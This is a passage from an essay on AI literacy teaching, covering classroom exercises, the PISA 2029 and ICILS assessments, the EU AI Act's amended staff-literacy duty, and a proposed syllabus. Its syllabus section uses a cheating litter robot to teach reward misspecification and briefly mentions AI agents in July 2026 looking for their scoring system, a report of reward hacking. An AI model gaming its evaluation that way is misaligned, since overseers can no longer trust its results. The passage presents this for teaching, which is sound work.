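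Many of the suggested activities are good, and some need no computer. Pupils recommend films to a character from a book, then compare their reasoning with how a streaming service uses customer data. They check a chatbot's restaurant tips for their home town, where they can easily spot anything made up. Older pupils look for features that may keep people using a chatbot, such as counts of consecutive days of use and replies that agree too readily.

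The material on how AI works is weaker. In one exercise for advanced learners, pupils explain how AI tools produce their outputs, "focussing on programmed processes rather than human qualities". This is a sensible way to discourage anthropomorphism, but the word "programmed" encourages pupils to think that programmers write a model's behaviour. The phrase "trained processes" would have avoided both errors.

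At the basic level, pupils should also know that AI "lacks authentic context or understanding". Experts disagree about whether models understand, so a teacher could give both sides in a few minutes, which would be more accurate and probably more interesting than teaching the claim as fact.

In another basic exercise, pupils match tools to tasks, such as "AI for summarising, search engines for research". When the framework appeared, chatbots could already search the web and search engines used language models, so the example was out of date.

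Pope and Tedre note that most classroom work with generative AI consists of prompting finished models. This approach has some merit, because a pupil who always checks references will avoid the worst mistakes without knowing why chatbots invent sources, just as most people can drive without being able to explain an engine. But cars have worked in much the same way for decades, while a rule about a particular chatbot may fail when the company adds a search tool. A pupil who understands how chatbots work can tell which rules still apply. Neither the framework nor the Finnish study provides evidence on which kind of teaching helps people use AI better.

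### PISA 2029

The OECD's PISA tests compare 15-year-olds across countries, and in 2029 they will include Media and AI Literacy. *Navigating an Evolving Digital World* (Vargas-Madriz, Piacentini and colleagues, 2026), the first draft of the plan, lists five competences: acting ethically, finding and using content, evaluating it, taking part in online life, and creating content. In a sample task, pupils receive instructions through a simulated chat, read a news site and search for other sources.

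This should show whether pupils can recognise an unreliable claim, but it will probably show much less about whether they know how developers train a model. The draft comes closest to that in its description of the highest level of evaluation, at which a student "critically analyses the mechanisms and biases of media/AI tools". Vargas-Madriz and colleagues acknowledge that the framework for schools is more technical. The OECD will revise these provisional levels after a pilot and a field trial.

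The Digital Skills and Jobs Platform's *Programme for International Student Assessment (PISA)* gives September 2026 as the date for the first results of PISA 2025, so results from the 2029 test are unlikely before 2030. By then, the simulated tools in the test may be out of date. Another international study, ICILS, will cover younger pupils. In 2028, its test of computational thinking will include tasks on AI for 13- and 14-year-olds in every participating country, according to IEA (2025), which runs the study.

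### The EU's duty on employers

Most adults have left school and will have to learn about AI some other way. Since February 2025, Article 4 of the EU's AI Act has required organisations that provide AI systems, or use them professionally, to do something about their staff's AI literacy. An amendment that came into force on 27 July 2026, according to AKOS's *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, made this duty weaker. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows both versions:

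| | Before the amendment | Now |
|---|---|---|
| What organisations must do | "take measures to ensure, to their best extent, a sufficient level of AI literacy" | "take measures to support the development of AI literacy" |
| Level that each person must reach | "Sufficient", with no definition | None that the organisation must guarantee |

The old wording was already vague and never required an exam, but it did require employers to aim for a result. Now they only have to support progress towards one. The amendment also directs the European Commission to publish practical examples, and the board of national representatives that advises on the Act to recommend common objectives.

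In *AI literacy*, the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur says employers don't need certificates, standard courses or an AI officer, but should give staff a general understanding of AI and consider the risks of the particular systems they use. It suggests starting with the basics, including machine learning and large language models, though its list of topics isn't binding. It also advises employers to keep records, because a lack of AI literacy could count as a breach of their duty of care if somebody suffers harm. The think tank interface similarly concludes that organisations must choose their own measures and be able to justify them.

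Some employers will use this freedom well. A hospital, for example, can teach doctors how its diagnostic system fails, which is more useful to them than a general lecture. Other employers will just show a slide about confidential data once a year and record who attended. The duty covers only people who work with AI systems on an organisation's behalf, so it does not help pensioners, who are among the least likely to know how a chatbot produces its answers.

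### A syllabus for a changing subject

Teachers could separate lasting knowledge about AI from knowledge that will go out of date. The following lessons are suggestions, and nobody has tested them as a set.

| Topic | Activity | How long the lesson should last |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Train one small model on fairy tales and another on recipes, then give both the same opening words | As long as developers train models on data |
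| Chance | Put the same question to a chatbot ten times, in ten new conversations | As long as products pick tokens at random |
| Model and product | Ask about yesterday's news with web search on and then off | The principle lasts, but the settings will change |
| Memory | Correct a chatbot, then ask the same question from somebody else's account | The principle lasts, but products will store more |
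| Wrong targets | Reward an imaginary robot for each piece of litter it picks up, then look for ways to cheat | Indefinitely |
| Current abilities | Test this year's chatbots on 20 tasks and record the product, the date and the number of attempts | About a year |

In the litter lesson, a pupil will soon suggest that the robot could empty the bin onto the floor and start again. Pupils who have found that trick themselves will have little trouble understanding what the July 2026 agents were doing when they looked for the scoring system.

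The last lesson would become more useful each year, because each class could repeat the tasks that earlier classes had set and compare the results. Pupils would see how quickly a statement such as "AI can't do this" goes out of date. Some tasks would also show AI failing at something easy, which would help correct the impression of pupils who have only seen it succeed.

The harder problem is finding people to teach all this. If AI is part of every subject, a history teacher may have to explain how AI models are trained without having learned it. Hake found that teachers' lack of training was one reason some interactive courses failed. Even with good teachers, public understanding could improve slowly, as Americans' knowledge of antibiotics did.
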